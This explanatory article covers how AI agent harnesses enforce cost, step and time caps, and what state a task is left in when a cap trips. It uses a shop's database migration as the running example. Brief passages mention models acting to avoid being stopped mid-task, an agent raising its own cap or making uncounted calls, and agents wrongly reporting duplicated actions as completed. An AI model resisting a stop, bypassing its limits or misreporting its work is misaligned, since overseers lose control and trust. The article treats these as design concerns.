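# What happens when an AI agent hits a spending, step or time cap mid-task

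## How agents run under caps and what a cap does and does not stop

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a cloud provider's control interface. Each step takes time and money, and the number of steps is hard to predict. People who run agents therefore often set a cap, which limits how much money, time, steps or tokens (the fragments of words in which providers measure and bill text) one run may use. The cap trips when the run reaches the limit and the system responds. This can happen at any point in the work. Sometimes the result is just incomplete, as with a half-written answer, but a database left half-moved may be in a worse state than if the agent had never touched it.

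### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, calls the model, runs its tools, counts usage and enforces caps. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit for building the company's coding agent into other software, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text, requests for tool calls (run this command, read that file), or both. The harness runs the calls and sends back the results, and the model replies again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool calls, and the harness passes that reply to the user as the answer.

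A turn is one round in which the model asks for tool calls and receives their results. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. On the first turn, the agent runs the tests and three fail. On the second, it reads the two relevant files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. The agent then reports the fix in a closing reply. A limit of two turns would have stopped the run after the agent found the problem but before it edited the file.

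The model only writes requests, which the harness carries out, so the model never accesses the file directly. The harness can therefore easily stop an agent by not making the next model call. This also makes the gap between turns the natural place to check a cap.

### What caps count and when the harness can check them

Harnesses differ in what they count toward a turn limit. Anthropic's limit counts only turns with tool calls. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a comparison of coding harnesses, capped the main conversation at 300 steps but did not count model calls by subagents, which are further instances of the model that an agent starts for parts of its task. Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*, set limits of 200 messages and 200 tool calls. The tool-call limit could never stop a run, because every tool call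 adds messages and the run reaches the message limit first.

Token caps also differ in what they count. Some count all input and output, so a long conversation uses up the cap quickly because the harness sends the accumulated history back to the model on every call. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts only the text that the agent generates, not the task description or tool results. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) weights tokens by their cost, with output at double the rate of fresh input and cached input (text that the provider has already processed) at a tenth of it. Some caps apply to a whole run and others to a single reply. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) sets both, with 128,000 tokens for the run and 1,024 for each reply, and hitting either limit ends the run.

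A money cap converts usage into dollars, so its accuracy depends on the harness's price list. Docker's software can run agents under limits on cost, tokens and time, but Docker's *Budget* warns that a model without pricing data adds nothing to the running total, so a run that used only such a model would never reach its money cap. Even with pricing data, the total may not match the bill. Anthropic describes the dollar total its kit reports as a cumulative estimate. The caps in Anthropic's *Session budgets*, which apply to agents the company hosts, use public list prices, so a customer with a negotiated discount reaches the cap before actually spending that amount.

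The main choice in setting a time cap is whether to count all elapsed time or only the time agents spend working. Avanesyan and colleagues gave each run one hour of elapsed time. Docker counts only working time, because a session sits idle while the user reads and types, and counting that idle time could trigger the cap before the agent had done anything.

These differences also affect when a cap can trip. The harness can check the turn count before it makes a call, but it gets the token count, and hence the cost, only when the reply arrives. Money and token caps therefore usually work by refusing the next call, which allows some overshoot, or spending past the cap by work already in progress. The harness can check the clock at any moment, even halfway through a command. Avanesyan and colleagues cancel the loop at the deadline, whereas Docker lets a model call or tool that is already running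 finish. Many harnesses also put a separate timeout on each action so that one stuck command cannot use up the whole allowance.

Developers can combine all of these caps. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) limited each run to two million tokens, two hours and 200 steps, and one of its three harnesses also had a $75 cap. The $75 cap did not stop any run. When several caps apply, the work stops at whichever is reached first, which may not be the one the user had in mind. A run can also have no caps, because Docker's software and Anthropic's kit both leave their limits off unless the developer sets them.

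### Caps at companies

Reporting from 2026 suggests that limits on AI use have become common at companies, but most of the published limits apply to a person's daily or monthly spending, not to a single run. Uber allows each employee $1,500 a month for each coding agent, a spokesperson told Bloomberg for *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Apple has cut the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 and plans to cut it to $100, according to unnamed sources in ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*, though Apple had not confirmed this when the article was published. The media agency PMG sets a limit of $50 a day, and someone who keeps hitting it gets a larger budget or advice on using other models, according to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*.

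The travel company Agoda commissioned a survey of more than 800 developers and engineering leaders in India and Southeast Asia. Agoda's *Four in five developers in Southeast Asia and India* (2026) reports that the share of developers working under some kind of usage limit rises from 41% at organisations with up to 50 employees to over 91% at those with more than 1,000. "Some kind of limit" is a broad category, and not every limit stops further use. Accenture pays centrally for $29 of Claude use per employee per month and charges anything beyond that to the project, which the company says is not a hard limit, according to Business Today's *AI is changing how you work*. Companies that have a policy also cannot always enforce it while an agent is running. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports a VentureBeat survey in which 21% of enterprises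 could not stop runaway agent spending in real time.

If an employee's allowance runs out while an agent is mid-task, the effect can be the same as that of a cap on the run, because the next model call does not go through.

### Consumption and effects

A cap limits the tokens, turns and time that an agent's run uses. The agent's tool calls also change things outside the loop, for example by editing a file, sending an email, deleting a table or renting a server. When the run hits the cap, the agent stops thinking and requesting new tool calls, but the effects of its earlier calls remain, and some continue to develop.

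Anthropic's hosted service is unusually exact about what its cap measures: model tokens, web searches at $10 per 1,000, and the session's running time at $0.08 an hour. If the agent uses the customer's credentials to rent a server from another cloud provider, the cap does not count that charge. The other provider bills for the server separately and keeps billing even after the agent stops.

A cap also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. When a run reached its step or time limit, *What Does a Harness Buy?* scored the code repository as the run had left it, including any edits the agent had made. That is sensible for a test, but in a working system someone has to deal with the unfinished edits.

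A cap can cover more of what an agent uses, up to a point. In *Agent in a Bottle*, agents could write programs that made their own calls to the model, and those calls counted against the same token budget. A harness with access to a cloud provider's prices could likewise add a server's rent to the running total. The cap would then trip somewhat earlier, but a person or a program would still have to switch the server off.

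A harness can stop the main loop and anything else it started and still controls. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, stops any background subagents when spending reaches the cap. A harness can't stop a cloud server or an import job on another company's machines unless the developer has built a way to do so.

An agent with a small budget can still have large effects. Deleting a database may take a single command, which uses about as much of the budget as listing the files in a folder. Limits on what an agent may do come from its permissions, such as a rule that blocks certain tools or requires approval first. These limits matter more when an agent has write access to a company's systems, because it can leave many changes behind. An agent that only reads documents loses just some notes if a cap stops it.

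### A database migration under a $10 cap

Suppose that a small shop asks an agent to move its customer records to a new cloud database. The work has five stages:

1. create a server for the new database, which costs $0.50 an hour
2. copy the records across in ten batches
3. switch the shop's application over to the new database
4. delete the old database
5. tell the user that the move is complete

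Each turn costs $0.20 and the cap is $10, so the agent has 50 turns. (Real turns vary in price, and later ones tend to cost more as the history grows.) The cap applies only to model usage. The server's rent is charged to the shop's ordinary cloud bill.

Suppose the agent needs eight turns to inspect the old database and set up the server, then seven turns per batch to copy the records, compare the counts and correct any errors. Six batches take 42 turns, which brings the total to 50, so the agent hits the cap just after batch six.

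At that moment, 60% of the records are in both databases and the rest are only in the old one. The application still uses the old database, so the shop can keep trading. The new server is still running and costing rent. The agent hasn't told the user anything, because that was the last stage. The record of which batches are complete may exist only in the agent's conversation history. The agent would need 28 more turns, costing $5.60, to finish the four remaining batches before it reached the switchover.

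### Four ways to respond

What happens next depends on how the developer has set up the harness.

- A hard stop means that the harness ends the run when the cap trips and gives the model no further turn.
- A soft warning is a message or countdown that tells the model how much budget is left without enforcing anything.
- A wind-down is a closing phase before the hard limit in which the agent may only finish, undo or report.
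- A pause is a stop that preserves the run's state so that it can continue if someone raises the cap.

Docker's budgets are hard stops. The run ends with a message naming the limit it hit and no offer to continue. Anthropic's hosted sessions pause, keeping their history and working environment, and resume when the customer changes or removes the budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* uses a soft warning, a countdown in the prompt that shows the agent after each step how many tokens remain and how many the last step used.

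Developers can combine these in one run, for instance a countdown throughout, backed by a hard stop. The table shows each separately. The wind-down's closing phase is assumed to cover the last five turns, so it starts at $9, when the agent is two turns into batch six.

| Response | What the harness does | State of the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Makes no further model call and ends the run at $10 | Six batches copied, the shop still on its old database, the new server running, no word from the agent |
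| Soft warning | Tells the model that the $10 is gone and keeps calling it | The agent can start batch seven, and finishing the copying would bring spending to $15.60 |
| Wind-down | Restricts the agent to finishing, undoing or reporting from $9, then ends the run at $10 | Either batch six is complete with no turn left for a report, or the agent has abandoned it and used the turns to delete the new server and write to the user |
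| Pause | Makes no further model call at $10 and saves the run's state | As after a hard stop, except that the agent can go on to batch seven if the shop raises the cap |

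## Hard stops

After a hard stop, the model gets no further turn, so the agent can't finish its work, undo any of it or write a last message. The harness can still save the conversation or print a standard notice, since neither requires a call to the model.

A harness can carry out a hard stop by killing a running action, letting the current turn finish and then stopping, or refusing to start an action that might not fit in the remaining budget. The choice affects how far the run can go past the cap and what state the work is in afterwards.

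### Killing an action in progress

Inspect, a model-testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cancels running code when the time runs out. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, the cancellation happens at the next yield point, where the code waits for something else, such as a reply from the model. Agents spend most of their time waiting for model replies or for commands to finish, so the cancellation usually takes effect almost at once.

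A harness that can kill actions can end a command that hangs, which the other two methods can't do. But killing leaves the most doubt about what happened. If the harness kills a command that was updating 5,000 customer records, the command may have updated all of them, some or none, and the output that would have shown which never arrives. If the command had handed the work to a remote database, the update may continue after the kill.

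### Stopping between turns

Inspect checks money and token limits when the agent's code calls the model, so a run that has used up its budget stops at that call. It handles time limits differently. Docker's agent checks all of its limits, including time, between turns.

By the end of a turn, the tools that the model requested have returned. The stop therefore doesn't cut a command short, and the conversation history shows what each one did. (A job that the agent started in the background may still be running.)

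However, a turn can end in the middle of a step in the task. In the migration, each batch takes seven turns, so six of every seven turn boundaries fall partway through a batch, for example after the agent has copied the records but before it has compared the counts. None of these six is a safe point, which is a moment when the agent can stop without leaving anything broken or half done.

### Refusing an action in advance

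Before a model call, the harness can estimate the most the call could cost by estimating the input length and setting a maximum length for the reply. If input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10 per million, a call with 60,000 input tokens and a reply of at most 8,000 tokens costs up to $0.20, with $0.12 for the input and up to $0.08 for the output. If the run has already spent $9.90 of its $10 cap, the harness refuses the call and the run ends $0.10 under the cap.

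Microsoft describes a policy of this kind in TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs. When the worst case would exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps either halts the run or lowers the limit on the length of the model's reply. In the example above, with $0.15 left, limiting the reply to 3,000 tokens would bring the worst case down to exactly $0.15. With $0.10 left, a shorter reply wouldn't help, because the input alone costs more than that.

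A simple check isn't enough when several calls run at once. Suppose that $0.30 is left and two subagents each want to make a call with a worst case of $0.20. Each call fits if the harness looks at it alone, so both go ahead and together they may cost $0.40. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, deals with this by distinguishing a check, which sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which does. Agent libOS is a prototype harness that manages agents in much the way that an operating system manages programs. For an action with a limit on what it may use, it proceeds as follows:

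1. It works out exactly what the action would touch, whether the agent has permission, and the most that the action could use.
2. It sets that maximum aside and records the intended action, both in one database transaction, so that either both entries exist or neither does. The action has not started yet.
3. It checks the permissions again and starts the action.
4. It records whether the action succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome.
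5. It replaces the reservation with the amount that the action actually used, which frees the rest for other work.

In the two-subagent case, the first reservation would take $0.20 and leave $0.10, so the harness would refuse the second call. Zhang notes that Agent libOS counts calls, tokens, data transferred and computing time, not money, but the same arithmetic works in dollars. Each charge also counts against the parent agent, the parent's parent and so on, so an agent can't get more budget by creating subagents.

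When an action's outcome is unknown, Agent libOS releases the reservation if it can establish that the action never started. If the action may have started and there is no better measurement of what it used, Agent libOS charges the maximum. It doesn't treat a timeout or a dead process as proof that nothing happened, and it doesn't blindly repeat the action after a restart.

Reserving the maximum sets aside more money than most calls use. If twenty subagents could each spend up to $0.50 but typically spend $0.20, their reservations add up to $10, the shop's whole budget, although the calls will probably cost only $4. The harness then has to run fewer subagents at a time or refuse calls that would have fitted. The method also requires an upper limit for every action, which is easy to set for a model call but harder for a tool that passes work to another company's service.

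### What current tools do at a cap

When an agent hits a turn or spending cap, Anthropic's kit gives the developer's program a result marked `error_max_turns` or `error_max_budget_usd`. Only a successful run's result has a field for the agent's final text, so the program has no answer to show the user. The capped result still includes the cost, the number of turns and a session ID, which the developer can use to resume the conversation. If the program made a single request, the kit also raises an error after delivering the result, and the program will stop unless it handles that error.

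Subagents' spending counts toward Anthropic's money cap. In version 2.1.217 or later of the company's coding agent, the software stops background subagents and blocks new ones once the run reaches the cap. If a message the user sent while the agent was working is still waiting when the agent hits its turn limit, the software starts a new turn for it and counts from zero again, so a session with a limit of 30 can exceed 30 turns.

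In OpenAI's kit for building agents, a run that exceeds its turn limit raises a MaxTurnsExceeded exception, an error that ends the program unless the program catches it. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the developer can instead supply a handler, a function that returns a final output in place of the exception. The documentation's example returns a fixed sentence telling the user that the agent couldn't finish within the limit and asking for a narrower request. This is still a hard stop, because the developer wrote the sentence beforehand and the model has no part in it. The user also doesn't learn from a fixed sentence how much of the work is complete, such as six batches out of ten.

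Docker's agent asks the user whether to continue when it reaches its iteration limit, but reaching a budget ends the run, and anyone who wants a higher budget has to edit the configuration file. Docker's reason is that someone set the budget deliberately as a ceiling. The stop message gives the amount used and the limit, as in Docker's example of a run that used $0.0312 of $0.0300. Docker's software also sends other programs a structured record of the stop so they can distinguish a stopped run from a completed one.

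TokenOps is less final. After a halt, it refuses every later model call in that run until a human operator resumes it.

### How far a run can overshoot

Docker's example run went 4% over its cap. The largest possible overshoot is easy to derive. Suppose that the cap is B, that at most n requests run at once, and that no request costs more than c. The harness starts a request only while recorded spending is below B. In the worst case, spending is just short of B when the last request starts, n requests are in progress, and each of them costs the full c. The harness starts nothing after that, so

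total spending < B + n × c

An agent that makes one request at a time can overshoot its spending cap by at most one request. Twenty subagents making requests at the same time, at $0.20 each, can overshoot by almost $4, so spending under a $10 cap can reach nearly $14.

The formula assumes that every subagent checks a shared total before each request. If the harness checks only when the main agent finishes a turn, and the subagents do all their work within that turn, c is the cost of a subagent's entire job. Twenty subagents that each take ten turns at $0.20 per turn could add $40.

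Separate totals are worse still, because each agent can spend up to the full cap. In a Microsoft test system, a research agent passed its findings to a second agent that summarised them. The two ran as separate processes and each counted only its own spending, so both could stay within the run's $2 cap while together spending $4. If the shop's main agent and its twenty subagents each had their own $10 counter, the limit for the run would be $210. Microsoft moved the count into a single ledger that both agents read and update. Docker likewise makes all the agents in a run draw on one shared budget.

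Even a shared ledger can be slightly out of date. Reading it before every call requires a network request, so by default TokenOps reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after the call. This is faster, but before the ledger is updated, another process may start a call that the true total would have ruled out.

The overshoot on a time cap depends on the longest action. If Docker's agent has a 15-minute cap and starts a two-hour import, it will run for at least two hours. A harness that kills the command avoids most of the overshoot but leaves it unclear how much of the import went through.

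A developer who can't accept any overshoot can set the cap lower. With twenty subagents at $0.20, a cap of $6 keeps the total below $10. But the same cap would stop a single agent at about $6 and leave almost $4 unused. Reservations avoid this because the amount the harness holds back depends on how many requests are in progress.

### A limit that doesn't depend on the model

The best argument for a hard stop is that, unlike a warning, it works even if the model doesn't respond sensibly. The harness keeps the count, so the run ends at the cap even if the agent is confused, keeps repeating a failing command, or is following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page.

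Microsoft keeps models out of the part of TokenOps that enforces limits because it believes an agent shouldn't decide whether to stop itself. To provoke a runaway, its engineers gave a research agent real search results with the prices hidden and some of the text cut off. The agent couldn't complete its task, so it kept searching. TokenOps switched it to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget, then limited the length of its replies, and halted the run at the cap.

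Microsoft reports that in 27 trials in two other settings, the average cost per run fell from $0.068 without controls to $0.014 with them, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. These are the developer's own figures for the whole set of policies, including the switch to cheaper models, so they don't show how much the hard stop contributed or whether the answers were right, which a cost cap can't check.

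The limit works only if the agent can't change or bypass it. An agent that can edit its own configuration file could raise the cap, and one with a separate password for the model provider could make calls that the harness doesn't count. In some tests, models have acted to avoid being stopped mid-task, which is another reason to keep the counter and the off switch outside their control.

### Crash-only software and Java's Thread.stop

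Software engineers disagreed about abrupt stops long before AI agents existed. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) argued that large internet services should have no separate shutdown procedure. No one can build a system that never crashes, so the software has to survive crashes anyway, and an orderly shutdown is an extra mechanism for developers to write and maintain. In the paper's design, a component is stopped only by crashing it and started only by running its recovery procedure.

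Recovery code normally runs only after rare failures, so its bugs can go unnoticed for years. A crash-only system runs this code at every start, which should make the code more reliable. The off switch is outside the component and uses none of its code, so it works even when the component is faulty. Likewise, a hard stop works even when the model is faulty.

Candea and Fox also found that restarting after a crash could be quicker than a clean restart. In what they call a casual comparison, the operating system Red Hat 8 took 75 seconds to restart after a crash and 104 seconds to restart cleanly, while Windows XP took 48 and 61 seconds. The crashes lost no important data. They add that systems often have a clean shutdown so that they can run faster in normal operation. For example, a file system works faster if it holds changes in memory before writing them to disk, but a crash can then lose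 data.

The argument applies fairly directly to agents. An agent's run can end at any moment because the network fails, the model provider has an outage or the machine restarts. If the developer has already protected the work against these interruptions, a hard stop at the cap adds no new danger.

By contrast, the programming language Java used to have a command, Thread.stop, that ended a thread immediately. Threads are sequences of instructions that run side by side in a program and share the same memory. According to OpenJDK's *Release Note*, Java's developers advised against using the command from 1998, disabled it in version 20 and removed it in version 26.

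Thread.stop was a problem because it released the locks of the thread it ended. A thread takes a lock before changing shared data, which keeps other threads away from the data until the change is complete. Suppose a thread has taken $100 from one account in memory and is about to add it to another. If Thread.stop ended the thread at that point, other threads could then read the accounts with $100 missing. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) points out that this happened without warning and that the damage might not show until hours or days later.

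In theory, the thread could have caught the stop and repaired the data, but OpenJDK gives two reasons why this isn't practical. The stop could arrive at almost any instruction, so a programmer would have to plan for an interruption at every one. A second stop could also arrive during the repair, just as an agent that starts cleaning up with $0.40 left could hit its spending cap before it finishes. OpenJDK recommends using a variable to signal that the thread should stop. The thread checks the variable regularly and finishes in an orderly way, at a point the programmer has chosen.

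The two positions rest on different assumptions about what survives the stop. Candea and Fox require strong boundaries between components, so a crashed component loses only its temporary data, and the important data sits in databases and similar stores that can themselves survive a crash. Java threads have no such boundary, so when one is stopped, the others carry on with any data it left damaged. A coding agent with its own copy of a repository is close to the crash-only case, because someone can delete the copy and start again. An agent that changes a live database is closer to a Java thread, because customers and other programs keep using whatever it leaves there.

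Crash-only design depends on several other conditions, and the shop's migration meets only some of them. One condition is leases, which are rights or resources that expire unless someone renews them.

| Condition for crash-only design | The migration at its $10 cap |
|---|---|
| Important information is in a durable store | The customer records are, but the list of completed batches may exist only in the conversation |
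| The system can safely repeat most requests | Copying a batch again is harmless if it overwrites the earlier copy, but not if it creates duplicates |
| Resources are on leases | The new server has no expiry date and keeps costing rent |
| Tasks are short, so a crash loses little | The agent needs 78 turns before it can switch the application over |
| Recovery follows every crash | After a terminal stop, nothing happens until a person notices |

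Candea and Fox's design pairs every crash with a recovery, but a budget stop usually comes with no restart. Their proposal also covers only systems within a single data centre, and they expected that many applications would not suit it. Stopping an agent between turns doesn't fully solve the problem either. As with the variable Java recommends for stopping a thread, no requested command is running when the check takes place, but a thread's programmer chooses where to put the check, while an agent's turn can end anywhere in the task.

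### What happened to 21 stopped runs

An experiment in *Agent in a Bottle* gives some idea of how much work a hard stop can waste. Ten models each attempted three tasks twice, for 60 runs in total. The tasks were to extract details such as material from product listings, to judge how well products matched shoppers' searches, and to estimate whether a language model had written a document. Each task involved 2.6 to 5.6 million items. Each run was limited to ten hours and five million tokens, weighted by cost. This was far too little to ask the model about every item, so the agent had to build something that used less of the budget, such as a short program or a small trained model, and write all its answers to one file before the budget ran out. The agent was told that the harness would stop the run at either limit, and it could look up its remaining budget at any time.

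The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the token cap, eight of them before the agent had delivered the file. Four of those eight runs used GPT 5.6 Sol, and the others used Qwen 3.8 Flash, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GLM 5.3. A run with no file scored the same as one that had given uninformative answers throughout, however much work the agent had done. In one run, a summary of GPT 5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned monitoring the budget. The agent then started a script that made thousands of model calls one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

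The researchers then repeated all 21 runs from the beginning. The instructions still stated the budgets, but the harness no longer ended the run when the agent exceeded them. The table shows the clearest changes. Each score is the average of the model's two runs at that task. Each task has its own measure, and a perfect score is always 1. On the detection task, guessing scores 0.5.

| Model and task | Original score | Score with the reruns |
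|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, judging search results | 0.198 | 0.272 |

Some of these gains are large, and Opus 5 scored higher than when the researchers asked it about documents one at a time. But the reruns hardly changed the overall result. Originally, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below the same model answering items individually, and with the reruns 47 did. Many of the weak results had nothing to do with the cap. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the first 49 lines of a file, treated them as the whole task and declared the task complete with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

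The reruns probably overstate how much the cap lowered scores. They were fresh attempts, so they don't show what the stopped runs would have produced with a little more budget. The researchers also repeated only the runs that had hit the cap. Some of these had scored very badly and might have done better on a second attempt even with the cap in place.

In another way, the experiment understates the risk. The agents worked in isolated environments that nobody else depended on, so the worst result of a stop was a missing file.

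## Half-finished operations and inconsistent state

A system is in a consistent state when its parts meet the conditions that should hold between them. For the shop, the database that the application uses must contain the latest version of every customer record and each customer only once. The shop's data is consistent after batch six, even though the migration is unfinished, because the application still uses the old database, which is complete.

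A change that takes several steps often leaves files or data in an inconsistent state partway through, even if every step works. Suppose an agent moves a file by copying it to a new folder and then deleting the original. If the run stops between the two steps, there are two copies, and someone may later edit the wrong one. The agent could instead delete the original first, keeping the contents only in its conversation, and then write the new copy. This gives the same result if the run finishes, but if it stops between the steps, there is no file at all.

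Sun, Wang and Li apply this idea to whole agent tasks in *Agentic Transaction* (2026). In their definition, a task's changes become final only if the task met its requirements and kept every such condition intact. Otherwise the system undoes or offsets the changes. Someone has to write the conditions down first. A program can easily compare record counts, but it can't check that customers who opted out of marketing are still opted out unless a person has specified that rule.

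### What an interruption does to different actions

How much damage a stop does depends on the action it interrupts. In the table, each batch contains 1,000 records.

| Class of action | Example from the migration | What an interruption leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Counting the records in the old database | Nothing has changed, and the agent can count again |
| All-or-nothing | Adding a batch in a single database transaction | All 1,000 records or none |
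| Multi-step and reversible | Copying a batch record by record | Some records copied, and the agent can copy the rest or delete them |
| Irreversible | Deleting the old database when there is no backup | If the deletion went through, the data is gone |
| Outcome unknown | Any change whose reply never arrived | The agent can't tell whether the change happened |

In automated planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state, according to *POLAR* (2026). In practice, some actions can be only partly undone. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent booking a holiday, which can get a refund on the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but can't take back the confirmation email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a middle class of partially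 compensable actions, and requires explicit permission for any action that nothing can offset.

Operations can also become harder to reverse over time. A deleted file can be restored while a backup exists. Pointing the shop's application at the new database is easy to reverse in the first minute and much harder after a day of trading.

### When no reply arrives

If an agent sends a request and gets no reply, it can't tell which of at least three cases applies: the request never took effect, it took effect but the reply was lost, or it is still in progress and will take effect later. This happens when a time cap kills a command or when the network fails.

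The natural response is to check whether the change happened and repeat the request only if it didn't. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested this approach by giving nine models office and engineering tasks on six simulated services, such as billing, email and software deployment, and making selected requests fail in controlled ways. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the request was still in progress, the strongest models duplicated it in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing, and sent it again before the original arrived.

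Li also proves that checking can't fully solve the problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within ten minutes if the original request has failed, which means it must repeat the request within that time. If the original request hasn't failed but will take effect after an hour, the agent sees the same thing during those ten minutes as it would after a failure. It therefore repeats the request, and the action happens twice.

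Waiting before the check helps if the delay is short and predictable. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes gave the right result in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%.

One advantage of a hard stop is that nothing repeats the request straight away. If someone resumes the run the next day, the original request has probably either taken effect or failed for good, so a check is more reliable than it would have been a few seconds after the stop. But somebody has to know to check. In 90% of the cases where an agent had duplicated an action, it reported the task as completed.

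### A stop during batch seven

Suppose the shop has raised its money cap, and a time cap now ends the run. The harness kills the command copying batch seven, and no confirmation arrives. The new database may contain anywhere from none to all of the batch's 1,000 records.

The best response is to undo the batch by deleting its records from the new database. This works however many records had arrived, so nobody has to count them. It can't lose any data, because the old database still has every record and the application still uses it. Deleting them also takes only one command, whereas finishing the copying would take at least 21 more turns for the last three batches alone.

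Before deleting the records, someone should check that the import has stopped on the database's side, or more records could arrive after the deletion. Once the records are deleted, the new database holds six complete batches, and a later run can continue from there. If nobody plans to continue, the new server should be deleted too, to avoid paying rent on it.

### A stop just after the switchover

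While the agent was copying, customers kept changing their details in the old database. Suppose 40 of them changed their address after the agent had copied their batch. The agent switches the application to the new database, intending to recopy those 40 records next, but the run stops first. The application now shows 40 out-of-date addresses, and the shop may send parcels to them.

Undoing the switch means pointing the application back at the old database. This would probably be fine in the first minute. A few hours later, perhaps 25 customers have changed their details in the new database, and those changes exist nowhere else. Switching back would then correct 40 records but lose the 25 customers' changes. To avoid the loss, the agent would first have to copy those changes to the old database, and a cap could interrupt that migration too.

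Finishing is safer. The agent finds the records that changed after their batch was copied and transfers them, skipping any that the customer has since updated in the new database. That might take two turns and cost $0.40. The longer the shop trades on the new database, the more work it takes to go back, while the work of finishing stays about the same. (This assumes that the old database stores the time of each change. Without that, the agent has to compare all the records to find the 40.)

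### A stop after the old database is gone

The agent compared record counts after each batch, but matching counts don't show that the contents arrived intact. The new database might have cut long addresses short or garbled accented letters. If the agent planned a full comparison at the end but deleted the old database first and then ran out of time, it would have deleted the original records without fully checking the copies.

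The agent can't undo the work because the original no longer exists. Finishing the task doesn't help much either, because the agent can look for obviously damaged records in the new database but has nothing to compare them with and no way to restore them. The shop has lost nothing if the copying went well, but otherwise only a separate backup can help, and a larger budget would make no difference.

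### Transactions

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a change that is all-or-nothing, survives failures once complete, and leaves the system in a correct state. A program opens a transaction, makes its changes, and sends the database a commit command to make them final. If the program stops before sending that command, the database discards the changes.

If the agent had put batch seven in a transaction, the new database would contain all 1,000 records or none. The agent might still not know which, because the connection could fail during the commit. But it could find out by looking up any one record from the batch once the database had finished processing the request.

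An ordinary transaction covers only one database. The migration also involves a second database, a cloud account and the application's settings. Some protocols can commit a change across several systems at once, but only if every system supports them. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web services and mail servers don't.

Transactions also have to be short. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) explains that long transactions hold on to database resources and delay shorter ones. An agent may think for many seconds between commands, so keeping one transaction open for all 70 turns of the copying could hold up other work on the database for hours. It is better to use one transaction per batch, with a single command that opens it, copies the records and commits.

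### A log written before each action

Databases protect transactions with a write-ahead log, a record of each change that they save before changing the data. A harness can similarly write each of the agent's intended actions to a log that will survive the run, carry the action out, and then log the result.

If the harness logs each action before starting it and logs the result afterward, then after a stop, an action with no log entry never started, and an action with a logged result has a known outcome. An action with an entry but no result may or may not have happened. If the harness wrote to the log only after each action, an interrupted action would have no entry and would look as if it had never started.

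In the migration, a log would preserve the list of completed batches. Writing the log uses no tokens, and it already exists when a hard stop occurs.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses such records to decide what to do after a crash. If a task was ready but there is no evidence that it had started, the prototype cancels it. If the task stopped partway through, a person has to review it, because the log can't show how far a command got. If the prototype had already approved the changes, it compares the files with its list of approved changes, then completes the work if they match and rolls it back if they don't.

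Zhang's Agent libOS can query the outside service for the outcome of an unsettled action, but only if the developer has set up a way to do so. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and the system can flag the task as needing attention.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's address to 12 Mill Lane is idempotent, but adding a new customer record isn't, because repeating it may create a duplicate.

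An idempotency key makes it safe to repeat a request of the second kind. The harness attaches a unique label to the request. The service carries out the request and stores the label with its reply. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored reply without carrying out the request again. An agent that doesn't know what happened to a request can then repeat it without checking, even if the first one is still in progress.

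When Li changed the simulated services so that every action that needed a key could take one, agents used keys in 98% of cases without special instructions. The share of cases with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either left the key off its first attempt or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to the end. It is therefore safer for the harness to create and reuse the key.

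In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), Mansoor, Phadke and Rana compute the key from the agent's identity and the action's type, content and time period. A harness that computes keys this way should save each key in its log, because recomputing it in a later period would give a different one.

Keys also expire. The services in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) store a key for 24 hours by default, and the test cases in *RetryBench* (2026) use the same period. If a run hits its cap on Friday evening and someone resumes it on Monday, the service may treat a repeated request as new. After the key expires, the agent should check what happened to the original request before sending another.

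### Sagas and compensating actions

Some tasks are too long for one transaction or involve several systems. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. The database system guarantees that either all of the steps succeed or compensating transactions offset the ones that took effect, as a refund offsets a charge.

Call the steps T1, T2 and so on up to Tn, and their compensating actions C1, C2 and so on. If everything works, the system runs T1, T2, …, Tn. If the saga fails after three steps, it runs T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1. The migration could look like this:

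| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Create the new server | Delete the server |
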